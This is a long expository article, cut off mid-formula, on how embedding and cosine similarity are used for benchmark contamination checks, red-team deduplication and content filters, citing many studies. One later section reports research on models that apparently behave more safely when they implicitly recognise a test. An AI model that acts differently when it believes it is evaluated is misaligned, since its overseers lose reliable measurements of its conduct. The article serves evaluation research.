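# Embedding similarity in AI safety evaluation, and its failures on dual-use, reversed and reworded text

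## Embeddings, cosine similarity and their place in safety evaluation

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder computes from a text. Software can then compare texts by the distance between their embeddings. Texts with close embeddings are usually related, and search engines use this to find pages that answer a question without repeating its words.

Teams that test AI systems for safety have adopted embedding similarity to help check whether a model has already seen the questions on a test, whether the prompts in a large attack set are really different attacks, and whether an incoming request resembles one already labelled harmful. Each check depends on whether texts mean the same thing, and embeddings give a quick numerical estimate. The estimate is often useful, but it also fails in ways that matter for safety. A toxicologist's question and a poisoner's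 can score as very similar, adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely change its score, and a reworded request can score as very different from the original. These failures are largely due to how encoders learn.

### Learning from neighbouring words

The oldest idea behind embeddings is the distributional hypothesis, that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with a reader who has never met the word "ongchoi" but keeps seeing it near mentions of garlic, rice and salty sauces. Spinach and chard appear in similar contexts, so the reader can correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

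A program can make the same inference by counting. For a given word, it counts how often every other word appears within four places of it, and the row of counts is that word's vector. In Wikipedia, "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near "information" 5, 3,982 and 3,325 times. For "digital" the counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "cherry" they are 442, 8 and 2. Even without a formula, the rows for "information" and "digital" are clearly the most alike.

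Later methods learn word vectors instead of counting. Word2vec, from 2013, gives every word a random vector and then trains a small classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from random words. When the training text contains "apricot jam", word2vec moves the vector for "apricot" a little closer to the one for "jam" and a little away from those of randomly chosen words, such as "matrix" or "Tolstoy". After training, only the classifier's weights are used, as the embeddings.

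The number of surrounding words the program uses affects which words it treats as similar. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg on the word "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, the word's nearest neighbours were other fictional schools. With a window of five, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood", which are not schools but belong to the same subject. Linguists call the first relation similarity and the second relatedness, which can hold between things that share practically no features, such as coffee and a cup.

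### Learning from pairs of texts

Safety pipelines mostly compare sentences, prompts and documents, so they need a single vector for each text. Current encoders are adapted from large language models. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's encoder, which produces a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), averages these vectors, and maps the average onto 3,072 numbers. Alibaba's encoders, described in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), instead use the model's internal state at the end of the text and produce between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on model size.

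The adaptation works by contrast. The developers collect pairs of texts that somebody or something has marked as related. They show the encoder one half of a pair together with its true partner and a crowd of wrong candidates, and they adjust the encoder so that the partner scores highest. For one pair the quantity to minimise is, leaving out refinements,

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) ]

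where s⁺ is the similarity to the true partner, the sⱼ are the similarities to the wrong candidates, and τ is a small constant called the temperature. The loss approaches zero as the partner pulls ahead of everything else.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a related pair. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, trained the E5 encoders on pairs collected automatically: Reddit posts with comments, questions with upvoted answers, titles with abstracts, and scientific papers with papers they cite. They began with about 1.3 billion pairs and kept about 270 million after filtering. OpenAI trained the encoders in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) on neighbouring pieces of text from the internet. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs. In their retrieval data, the "positive"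 text is a document relevant to a query, which is a much looser relation than having the same meaning.

The choice of wrong candidates matters just as much. Wang and colleagues used the passages from the other pairs in the same training batch, which held 32,768 pairs. Nearly all of those passages will be about a different topic from the query. If the query is about sourdough, an encoder that detects only that a passage is about bread can already rule out most of the wrong candidates, and it gains little from representing what the passage says about bread. A comment that contradicts a post is still treated as a match for it. The word-level methods have the same bias for the same reason, since "hot" and "cold" both appear near words like "weather", "soup" and "tap".

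Developers try to counter this by training on "hard negatives", wrong candidates that look right. Wang and colleagues added them in a second stage of training, and some were sentences that contradict the query. Google's recipe uses hard negatives too. This teaches an encoder some sensitivity to what a text asserts, so encoders detect more than topic. But Wang and colleagues describe their second-stage datasets as small, and this stage follows training on hundreds of millions of pairs in which shared subject matter was usually enough to identify the right match.

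### From a score to a decision

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths so that common words don't look similar to everything merely because their counts are large. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. On the Wikipedia counts above, "digital" and "information" score 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" score 0.018.

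Trained encoders rarely use the full range of cosine scores. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, computed the cosines between all pairs of about 80,000 English words and found that vectors from several large language models gave random pairs markedly higher scores than older encoders did. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) recommends reporting the score of random pairs before any other result. If unrelated comments already have a cosine of 0.9, shared meaning can raise the score only slightly.

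The loss function makes this less surprising. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged because the addition cancels out of the fraction, so training rewards gaps between scores and does little to constrain their general level. The gaps can be small. With the temperature of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues used, a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies the correct partner's odds against a wrong candidate by e⁵, or about 148. They note that absolute scores are hard to interpret. A cosine of 0.8 may indicate a strong match with one encoder but be typical of unrelated texts with another.

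Pipelines turn scores into decisions by one of two rules, or a mixture. The nearest-neighbour rule ranks all stored texts by their cosine with the new one and returns the top few, however low the scores are. The threshold rule fixes a number and treats any pair that scores above it as matching, however many or few there are. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of attacks on language models, combines them. It finds the k stored examples nearest to an input, takes the share of them that carry the label "malicious", and raises an alarm if the share, averaged over several layers of the model, reaches a threshold. (It compares a model's internal activations instead of the output of a separate encoder, but the arithmetic is the same.)

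At any threshold, a filter can miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones. Suppose it scores four harmful requests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, it flags two of the four harmful requests, a true-positive rate of 50%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 flags every harmful request but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

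The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a harmful request, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

A respectable AUROC can be misleading. A filter that handles a million innocent requests a day and wrongly flags 1% of them blocks 10,000 requests, so operators care about the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds using that 1% limit. On one English benchmark, its filter had an AUROC of 0.83 but caught only about a quarter of the unsafe prompts at that limit.

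### Four uses in safety work

Safety teams apply these rules in four main places.

- Contamination detection compares the items of a test with the documents in a model's training data, looking for copies or equivalents. A wrong match throws out a sound test item or useful training text, while a missed match leaves a leaked item in place, and the model's score then overstates what it can do.
- Red-team deduplication compares attack prompts with one another, so that testers can discard repeats and see how varied their collection is. A wrong match deletes an attack that nobody else in the set was trying, while a missed match lets one trick count many times over.
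- Retrieval of harmful examples compares a new text with a reference library of labelled ones and hands the nearest to a classifier, a model judge or a human reviewer. A wrong match puts misleading precedents in front of whoever decides, and a missed match withholds the one precedent that would have settled the case.
- Content filtering compares a user's request with stored harmful requests and blocks it if the best score passes the threshold. A wrong match refuses somebody with a legitimate question, and a missed match delivers a harmful request to the model.

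Whether anything checks a cosine match afterwards makes a large difference. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used cosine similarity only to list candidate pairs, then had a model judge read a sample of them. They explain that a high cosine does not imply that two problems need the same solution. In an arrangement like theirs, a wrong match adds one more reading, and only missed matches cause lasting errors. Alanova and colleagues' filter has no second check, so it relies on the cosine alone. So does the redundancy check in *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of nearly 30,000 attacks on models that read images as well as text. It groups text prompts whose pairwise cosine reaches a threshold, keeps one prompt per group and counts the others as redundant.

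### The case for the method

The most obvious argument for embeddings is that they take less computation than a model judge. Comparing 1,000 test items with 10 million documents would take a model judge 10 billion judgements. An encoder processes each of the 10,001,000 texts once, and the rest is multiplication, which computers do very fast. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight graphics processors. The text was a 1% sample of the data on which the open model Olmo 3 first trained, plus all of its later training data. The document vectors can be reused, so a new test requires embedding only its own items.

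A team can also build an embedding filter without training a model. Alanova and colleagues built one from an existing multilingual encoder, a library of 13,811 unsafe English prompts and a threshold chosen on validation data. The filter sits outside the model, so it works even when its operator cannot see or change the model's weights. To cover a new attack, an operator can add an example to the library the same day, though Alanova and colleagues found that larger libraries also raise more false alarms.

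The main argument for using embeddings in safety evaluation is that they can catch rewordings that string matching misses. The traditional check for contamination is n-gram overlap, which searches for shared runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, report that the developers of GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words and those of GPT-4 for shared runs of 50 characters. Changing one word in every dozen leaves no 13-word run to find, and translating the text removes even short runs. Ravaut and colleagues judge embedding similarity more robust to paraphrase, but note that it requires choosing a threshold.

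Spiesberger and colleagues collected confirmed semantic duplicates of programming problems, which are training texts equivalent in content to a test item but different in wording or code. They ran the standard decontamination methods, most of which match strings, on these duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. This is good evidence that string matching misses many duplicates. It is weaker evidence of how many duplicates embeddings catch, because an embedding search found every duplicate in the comparison, so the count excludes any that the encoder placed far from the test item.

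### Topic, action and wording: an idealised example

Embedding similarity can catch rewordings only if a change of wording moves the embedding less than a change of meaning does. Whether it does depends on how much of the embedding encodes wording and how much encodes meaning. The toy model below illustrates this, though no real encoder separates the two so cleanly.

Suppose that each request's embedding is a vector of length 1 with three orthogonal parts, one each for the topic, the requested action and the wording. The squared lengths of these parts are p, q and r, which sum to 1. The cosine between two requests is then the sum of the contributions from each part. A part that is the same in both requests contributes its full squared length, and a part in which they are unrelated contributes zero.

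The request "How do I switch on the alarm in my house?" scores p + r, or 1 − q, against the same question with "off" in place of "on", because the two share a topic and wording but differ in action. It scores p + q, or 1 − r, against a request for the steps to arm a home security system, which shares its topic and action but is worded differently. The opposite request therefore outranks the paraphrase whenever q is smaller than r.

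With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the opposite request scores 0.9 and the paraphrase 0.7, so a threshold of 0.8 accepts the opposite request and rejects the paraphrase. No threshold accepts the paraphrase alone; 0.65 accepts both and 0.95 accepts neither. If "on" and "off" point in opposite directions instead of unrelated ones, the action part subtracts its share and the opposite request scores 1 − 2q, or 0.8, which is still higher than the paraphrase. Only an encoder with a larger q or a smaller r would score the paraphrase higher, and contrastive training with random wrong candidates mostly affects p.

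Real encoders sometimes give a sentence a higher similarity score with its reversal than with a rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a pair of long sentences about a grant programme that are identical except that one has "may very well be" where the other has "may be". Their cosine under the encoder SONAR is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. A single pair proves little, but Mahajan and colleagues tested seven models on sentences written by a language model, each built around one of 1,200 different words. In all seven, replacing a word with its antonym moved the sentence's embedding by a smaller angle, on average, than paraphrasing the sentence did. For Sentence-BERT, a widely used encoder, the average angles were 27.2° and 42.6°, which correspond to cosines of about 0.89 and 0.74. The comparison was uneven because the antonym swap changed only one word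 and the paraphrases changed more. The same imbalance is common in requests, since changing one word is often enough to reverse a request, while rewording it properly changes most of its words.

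## Finding leaked test items in training data

A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Those questions can get into training data without anyone cheating. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists three ways this happens: web pages quote test questions, developers build synthetic training data from the questions, and public datasets sometimes include the portion their makers set aside for testing.

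### The search, step by step

Details vary between teams, but the usual procedure is this:

1. Developers cut the training documents into pieces, because one test question in a long document would barely affect the document's embedding. Spiesberger and colleagues used pieces of 50 to 2,048 tokens. Some teams also strip out instructions that recur across a dataset, which would otherwise make unrelated samples look alike.
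2. An encoder computes an embedding for every piece and every test item.
3. For each test item, the software keeps the k nearest pieces by cosine.
4. A threshold or a model judge decides which of these neighbours are leaks.
5. The developers delete the matching training text, or keep it and drop the affected items from the test.

Step 3 limits the number of pairs a model judge has to check. With 1,000 test items and k = 100, the judge checks 100,000 pairs, however large the corpus is. But it never checks a duplicate ranked 101st or lower, so k also limits which duplicates the search can find.

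The developers must also decide which part of a test item to embed. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for several tests, including MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They embedded each exercise and its solution separately when searching raw pretraining text, since either might appear alone. They embedded the two together when searching instruction data, to match its format of prompts paired with responses.

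### String matching is still common

Many developers only match strings instead of using embeddings. The K2-Horizon team searched for runs of eight tokens shared by their training data and 18 tests, and removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of the matches were near-exact copies. *K2-Horizon* states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

String matching also produces false alarms. *MiST* (2026), which describes language models for cybersecurity, reports that a 13-gram filter removed about 3.78% of the training samples. Most of the removed samples were synthetic texts built around entries in public catalogues of attack techniques and software vulnerabilities. The tests cite some of the same entries, so some of these samples may have shared little more than an identifier with a test question. Multiple-choice tests cause a similar problem. Two different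 algebra questions can both end with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", a list long enough to count as a match.

### Rephrased tests and a two-stage remedy

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much leaked test questions can raise a model's score even when reworded. They had a language model rewrite each question, and asked for another version if a detector still recognised it. The changes could be as slight as turning "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" into "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", with similar changes to the rest of the problem.

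Yang and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 2 models on the rewritten questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. A related programming model rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. These gains show a worst case, because the MMLU models made 16 passes over the rewritten questions, probably far more exposure than an accidental leak would give. 10-gram matching, one of the detectors the researchers tested, found none of the rewritten questions.

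Embedding similarity detected reworded test questions better than string matching did, but its performance varied by subject. Yang and colleagues tested each detector on questions from three MMLU subjects, using equal numbers of true rewordings and random pairs. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the true-positive rate with precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real matches) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With a cosine threshold of 0.5, one encoder scored 0.985 in both abstract algebra and sociology but 0.805 in US history. A multilingual encoder scored 0.934 in abstract algebra, 0.985 in sociology and 0.111 in US history.

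Yang and colleagues say the history result arises because the method struggles to tell a rephrased question from other questions in the same subject. That explanation fits the first encoder's result but fits the multilingual encoder's less well. On a sample that is half rewordings, an F1 of 0.111 is only possible if the detector missed at least 88% of them, regardless of what else it flagged. The 0.111 also looks odd because the same encoder scored 0.985 on Chinese translations of the history questions. It is a single table entry, so it is weak evidence.

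Their evidence about thresholds is more convincing. They compared the questions within each subject and found that typical similarity scores differed widely between subjects. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded questions in sociology. Lowering it to 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra, where the questions are more alike. A test like MMLU therefore has no single good threshold, even when the encoder stays the same.

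Their LLM decontaminator replaces the threshold with a second stage. An embedding search finds the k training texts most similar to each test item, and a strong language model then judges whether each text is a rewording of the item. The embeddings only have to place a true duplicate among the top k and no longer have to separate it from its neighbours. The method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the English rewordings for the same three subjects.

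The method also found leaks that nobody had reported. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples written by an OpenAI model, 21 examples were rewordings of HumanEval problems. In samples of large code and web corpora, the method found rewordings of between 8% and 19% of the HumanEval problems. The training portion of MATH, a collection of competition problems, contained leaks from its test portion. One test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training question asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

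### What a bare threshold removes

The developers of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's 2024 family of open models, tried embedding matching but decided against it. They found it hard to tell a paraphrase of a test item from a text that merely came from the same distribution, as two school arithmetic problems might, and chose 8-gram matching instead. The developers of Foundation-Sec, a 2025 cybersecurity model, did use embeddings, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 as candidates.

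Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured how often a threshold is wrong. The study covers 16 open collections of mathematics problems, with about 1.67 million items, and six mathematics tests. An existing pipeline had picked out 21,796 candidate pairs by string matching and by cosine similarity between embeddings from the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 encoders. Two reviewers labelled 594 of these pairs without seeing the scores, and a third review settled their disagreements. Xin then compared several removal rules against the labels.

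The rates in the table come from 146 of those pairs, drawn from collections and test questions that Xin had held back. The last column shows total removals across all 16 collections. Each cosine rule also removes whatever string matching flags.

| Removal rule | Precision | True-positive rate | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| String matching | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
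| Cosine of 0.80 or more | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Cosine of 0.85 or more | 28% | 97% | 7,701 |
| Cosine of 0.90 or more | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Cosine of 0.95 or more | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| With a model judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

No threshold does well on both measures. Xin also tried a threshold of 0.98, which gave exactly the same rates as string matching alone. Precision dropped back to 70% because the false alarms from string matching remained. On the larger sample that Xin used for calibration, no cosine rule had a precision above 22%.

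A second sample covered whole items instead of pairs, since an item with one false match might also have a genuine one. The reviewers checked every candidate match for 80 training items that had at least one. The 0.80 rule would have removed 59 of these items, 52 of them by mistake. Mathematics collections often reuse templates with new names and numbers, and a cosine threshold cannot separate a new problem on an old template from a reworded test question.

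The judge's results are good but rest on less evidence than the percentages suggest. In the sample of 80, the rule with a judge removed only six items, none of them clearly by mistake. The true-positive rates count only leaks among the pipeline's candidates, and the embedding search returned nothing with a cosine below 0.80. A reworded problem that scored 0.7 and shared few words with the original would not appear in the study. The search cutoff also nearly guaranteed the 99% for the 0.80 rule.

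### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues looked further down the ranking. They searched Olmo 3's training data for equivalents of MBPP exercises and of harder problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. For each problem and each of five training datasets, they took either the nearest 100 texts or a random 100 from the top 0.1% by cosine similarity. One of Google's Gemini models judged whether each text was equivalent to the problem, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs it flagged.

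They count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test problem. A more general problem therefore counts too, even if it looks quite different. They call the presence of such texts soft contamination.

The share of matches that were true duplicates rose steeply with cosine similarity. It was under 1% below about 0.35, climbed fastest between 0.4 and 0.7, and was between 60% and 85% above 0.8. The score is therefore informative, but at least 15% of the matches above 0.8 were wrong. Many true duplicates also scored well below 0.8, so a strict threshold would have missed them.

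Taking only the closest match works no better. The nearest training text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among their 100 nearest texts. The MBPP exercises are simpler and more common, and about 90% had a duplicate as their nearest match. All of them had one in the top 100. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match (k = 1) in several of their searches, so their counts of leaked items are probably too low.

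The counts in the Olmo study are probably too low as well. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, but it missed 30.4% of the pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of a CodeForces problem. They also searched only a 1% sample of the pretraining data.

None of the standard removal methods caught more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. Even together, they removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. One method, which used embeddings from a model trained on code and a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates. An embedding search had found all of these duplicates, so the failure came from that method's encoder and threshold, not from embeddings in general.

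Spiesberger and colleagues found that most pairs with a cosine above 0.8 were duplicates, while Xin found that most were not. The studies used different encoders, whose scores have different ranges, and they also covered different subjects and defined a leak differently. A developer who applied the programming study's 0.8 threshold to Xin's mathematics data would have deleted about twelve times as many items as the judge did, most of them probably harmless.

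#### Do near neighbours raise scores too?

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on text close to a test item gives a model an unfair advantage, which could justify those deletions. They trained Olmo 3 on different kinds of text. One of their tests was MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that each require a chain of deductions. The model scored 66.0% before this training. After training on duplicates of half the mysteries, it scored about 86% to 88% on both halves. After training on the texts nearest to the mysteries by cosine similarity, none of which were duplicates, it scored 68.6% with texts from one source and 65.3% with texts from another.

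The pattern on MBPP was similar but weaker. The model scored 46.4% before training, 53.6% on the unseen half after training on duplicates of the other half, and 48.8% after training on near neighbours. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on near neighbours lowered the score from 36.9% to 22.9%, but training on semantic duplicates barely helped either.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication causes the gains and that similarity alone does not. None of the three tests contradicts this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Olmo data contained nothing very similar to a MuSR mystery, with the highest cosine around 0.4. On MBPP, the gap of about five points between duplicates and neighbours is small given standard errors of about 3.5 points on each score. The results don't support deleting everything similar to a test item, but a comparison using neighbours with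 a cosine of 0.8 or more would be a stronger test.

Even rare duplicates can raise test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. They then trained three models on ordinary data mixed with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, each at that rate, so that duplicates made up 5% of the mixture. On the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the mixture, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. Even so, deleting the duplicates of one test item does not fully protect its score if duplicates of similar items stay in the data.

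### NVIDIA's four-stage pipeline

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, October 2026) describes a version of the two-stage remedy. NVIDIA checked in four stages whether any of 30 tests had leaked into its post-training data, all of the data used to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

- Normalisation reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out text that recurs across the dataset.
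- Retrieval compares the sample with every test question in two ways. One counts how many of the question's n-grams appear in the sample. The other cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes, embeds them, and takes the highest cosine between any two windows.
- Verification sends shortlisted pairs to a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6. A pair qualifies if its cosine reaches 0.75 or if half of the question's n-grams appear in the sample. The judge gives the pair one of six labels, four of which count as contamination, and rates the severity from 0 to 4.
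- Removal deletes any sample that receives a contamination label with a severity of 3 or 4.

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. They matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of the total, from 22 of the 30 tests. About 3% of the pairs the judge assessed were severe contamination. If NVIDIA had deleted every shortlisted sample, nearly all of the matches behind those deletions would have been harmless or minor.

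NVIDIA warns that similarity in style can bias the embedding score. Two exam questions can score high because they share a layout and stock phrases. The judge therefore has a separate label for pairs that share only a topic, subject area or format, and these pairs do not count as contamination.

Some of the leaks the pipeline caught show why NVIDIA did not rely on string matching. The training data contained competition problems translated into Chinese, some with a changed final question. Where the original asked for a fraction, the new version asked for the sum of its numerator and denominator. Such a problem shares almost no n-grams with the test question, but a model that learns to solve it also learns the answer to the original.

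To measure the pipeline's accuracy, NVIDIA researchers simulated leaks by altering the questions of two tests in 13 ways, including typing errors, cropping, paraphrase and translation. They mixed the altered questions with questions from other tests in the same field. For Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, n-gram overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, a cosine threshold of 0.85 found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. Across both tests, the judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 questions that were not leaks. With all three methods combined, the pipeline found more than 90% of the paraphrases but only 65% to 74% of the questions that a language model had rewritten in more general terms.

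The cosine threshold flagged none of the innocent Terminal-Bench comparison questions. This seems to contradict Xin's result with the same encoder, where the 0.85 rule removed 25 items from a sample of whole items, 19 of them by mistake. The results probably differ because the innocent examples were chosen differently. NVIDIA's came from a different test in the same field, while Xin's were pairs that a pipeline had already picked out as suspicious, many of them built on one template. A threshold that looks reliable against loosely related items fails on closely related ones, and a real training set contains both.

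The two studies also disagree about what a leak is. Yang and colleagues raised this question in 2023 with two puzzles about ages. In one, Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24. In the other, Diane will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's when she turns 30. The reasoning is the same, but the numbers differ. Xin counts removing such a problem as a mistake. NVIDIA tells its judge to treat it as a form of contamination, and removes it if the judge considers the contamination severe. By NVIDIA's definition, some of Xin's 52 mistaken removals might have been correct. A better encoder would not settle this disagreement, which is about how much practice on similar problems a fair test allows.

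A judge also cannot catch leaks that the search fails to retrieve. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that a contaminated sample always stays in the data if it falls outside a question's top candidates or below the 0.75 gate. Most teams that use a judge have not measured how many leaks they miss this way, because they would have to read pairs that the search ranked low.

### From capability tests to safety tests

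Almost all of this evidence comes from capability tests in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Two of NVIDIA's 30 tests concern safety (one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the other social bias), but its headline counts combine all 30.

Some of the findings should also apply to safety tests. String matching will miss a reworded harmful request for the same reason that it misses a reworded algebra question, and a search can still miss a duplicate that ranks too low. The thresholds and error rates will probably be different, because they already vary widely between mathematics and programming, or between two subjects of one exam.

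The definition of a duplicate is harder to carry over to refusal tests, which present a model with harmful requests and count how many it declines. Spiesberger and colleagues can ask whether solving one programming problem is enough to solve another, but refusal tests have no equivalent question. If a model learns to refuse a request for one poison and then refuses a request for a different poison, that may be a leak or the intended result of the training. Safety training data is supposed to contain harmful requests on the subjects that the tests cover, so an embedding search will return many close neighbours for almost every test prompt. Deleting them all would remove much of the safety training.

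A leaked refusal test makes a model look safer than it is, while a leaked test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen, makes it look more dangerous. The second error is less worrying for a developer deciding whether to release the model.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) measured overlap directly while studying how the last text used to pretrain a small model affects its later behaviour. One collection of this text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. The researchers compared it with the prompts of three refusal tests. Of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 196 overlapped with the collection, including 185 exact copies. The overlap was much smaller for AdvBench (2 of 520 prompts) and for the unsafe prompts in XSTest (3 of 200).

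The figure is high because Lu and colleagues built their collection partly from BeaverTails itself. It measures overlap between training and test data that share a source, so it provides little evidence of how often refusal tests leak in general. It also provides little evidence for the value of embeddings, since exact string matching would have found 94% of the overlapping prompts.

The study's main result held after Lu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts found in the audit. The model trained last on safety text still lost less of its tendency to refuse during later training than a model trained last on web text, by 5.2 percentage points on BeaverTails, 3.3 on AdvBench and 16.2 on XSTest. XSTest had almost no overlap with the training data, so leaked prompts cannot account for the largest difference.

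### Leaks with no shared items

A model can also learn about a test without seeing any of its questions. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) studied what they call evaluation meta-knowledge, or knowledge of the features that tests tend to have. They listed seven features, including ethical dilemmas, conflicting goals, placeholder text and unusually broad access to other people's systems or data. They then generated about 106 million tokens of documents that described these features without reproducing test items, and trained three models on them.

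Two of the three models refused more harmful requests afterwards. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will use software tools to carry out harmful tasks, the refusal rate rose from 9.7% to 30.7% for NVIDIA's Nemotron model and from 8.0% to 22.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3. Training Qwen3 on ordinary web pages instead lowered its rate to 5.1%, so further training alone does not explain the rise. The third model's rate, that of GLM 4.7 Flash, fell from 50.0% to 43.4%.

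The models also did less harm when they did not refuse. In scenarios that tempt a model to act against the people it works for, Nemotron's rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8%. GLM's fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but training on ordinary web pages lowered it to 8.0%, so GLM's drop can't be attributed specifically to the documents about tests.

Deckenbach and colleagues argue that the models implicitly recognise a test and behave better because of it. When they kept only the responses in which Nemotron never mentioned being tested, it was still safer than before the training on five of six benchmarks. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model openly reasons that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour, but the training may still have made the models more cautious everywhere. Nemotron also refused more of the harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (12.2%, up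 from 4.5%), which is what general caution would produce. Qwen3's refusal rate on those requests hardly changed, so general caution is a less likely explanation for that model. A comparison on ordinary requests that don't resemble a test would help to distinguish general caution from implicit test recognition.

If the effect is real, no search of the kind described above can find its source. Such a search compares one test item with one training text at a time, looking for shared content, but the information lies in the relation between many documents and the general form of a test, which a pairwise score does not measure. For example, a document explaining that safety tests often contain placeholder names is not a version of any particular test item. A model judge comparing it with an AgentHarm task would correctly call the two different, and a perfect encoder would correctly place them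 apart. Lowering the threshold enough to match the document would also match news reports, research papers and other texts that discuss harmful requests.

Deckenbach and colleagues suggest keeping documents about evaluation methods out of the pretraining data. Embeddings could help find these documents, because this is a search by topic and the query would be a description of how tests work, not a test item. Such a filter would also remove much of the published research on AI evaluation, so a model would have much less material from which to learn how to help with that research.

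## Removing duplicate red-team prompts and measuring their variety

Most safety tests report an average, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused, and duplicate prompts distort it. If ten of 100 prompts are versions of the same trick, a model that falls for it loses ten points, which its developer can regain by fixing that one weakness. Duplicates also make the average look more precise than it is. The usual error bars are calculated as if every prompt added new evidence, but the tenth version of a trick adds little after the first nine.

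### How many prompts a test set is worth

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect for *FUSE*, a test that compares the dangerous capabilities of language models and includes 200 harmful queries about chemistry and biology. They looked for duplicates using character overlap rather than embeddings. To compare two queries, they divided the number of eight-character runs found in both by the number found in either.

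At a threshold of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant. All of them came from a set of 66 queries on laboratory protocols, which fell into 28 groups. Jin and colleagues therefore count the 200 queries as 162. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent queries, so treating all 200 as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

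That correction may be too small. It suits a test that counts each group once, but FUSE's scores average the responses to all the queries, so a group of 12 near-copies carries 12 times the weight of a single query. If a model treated all the copies in a group alike, the effective number of queries would be

n_eff = (Σ m)² / Σ m²

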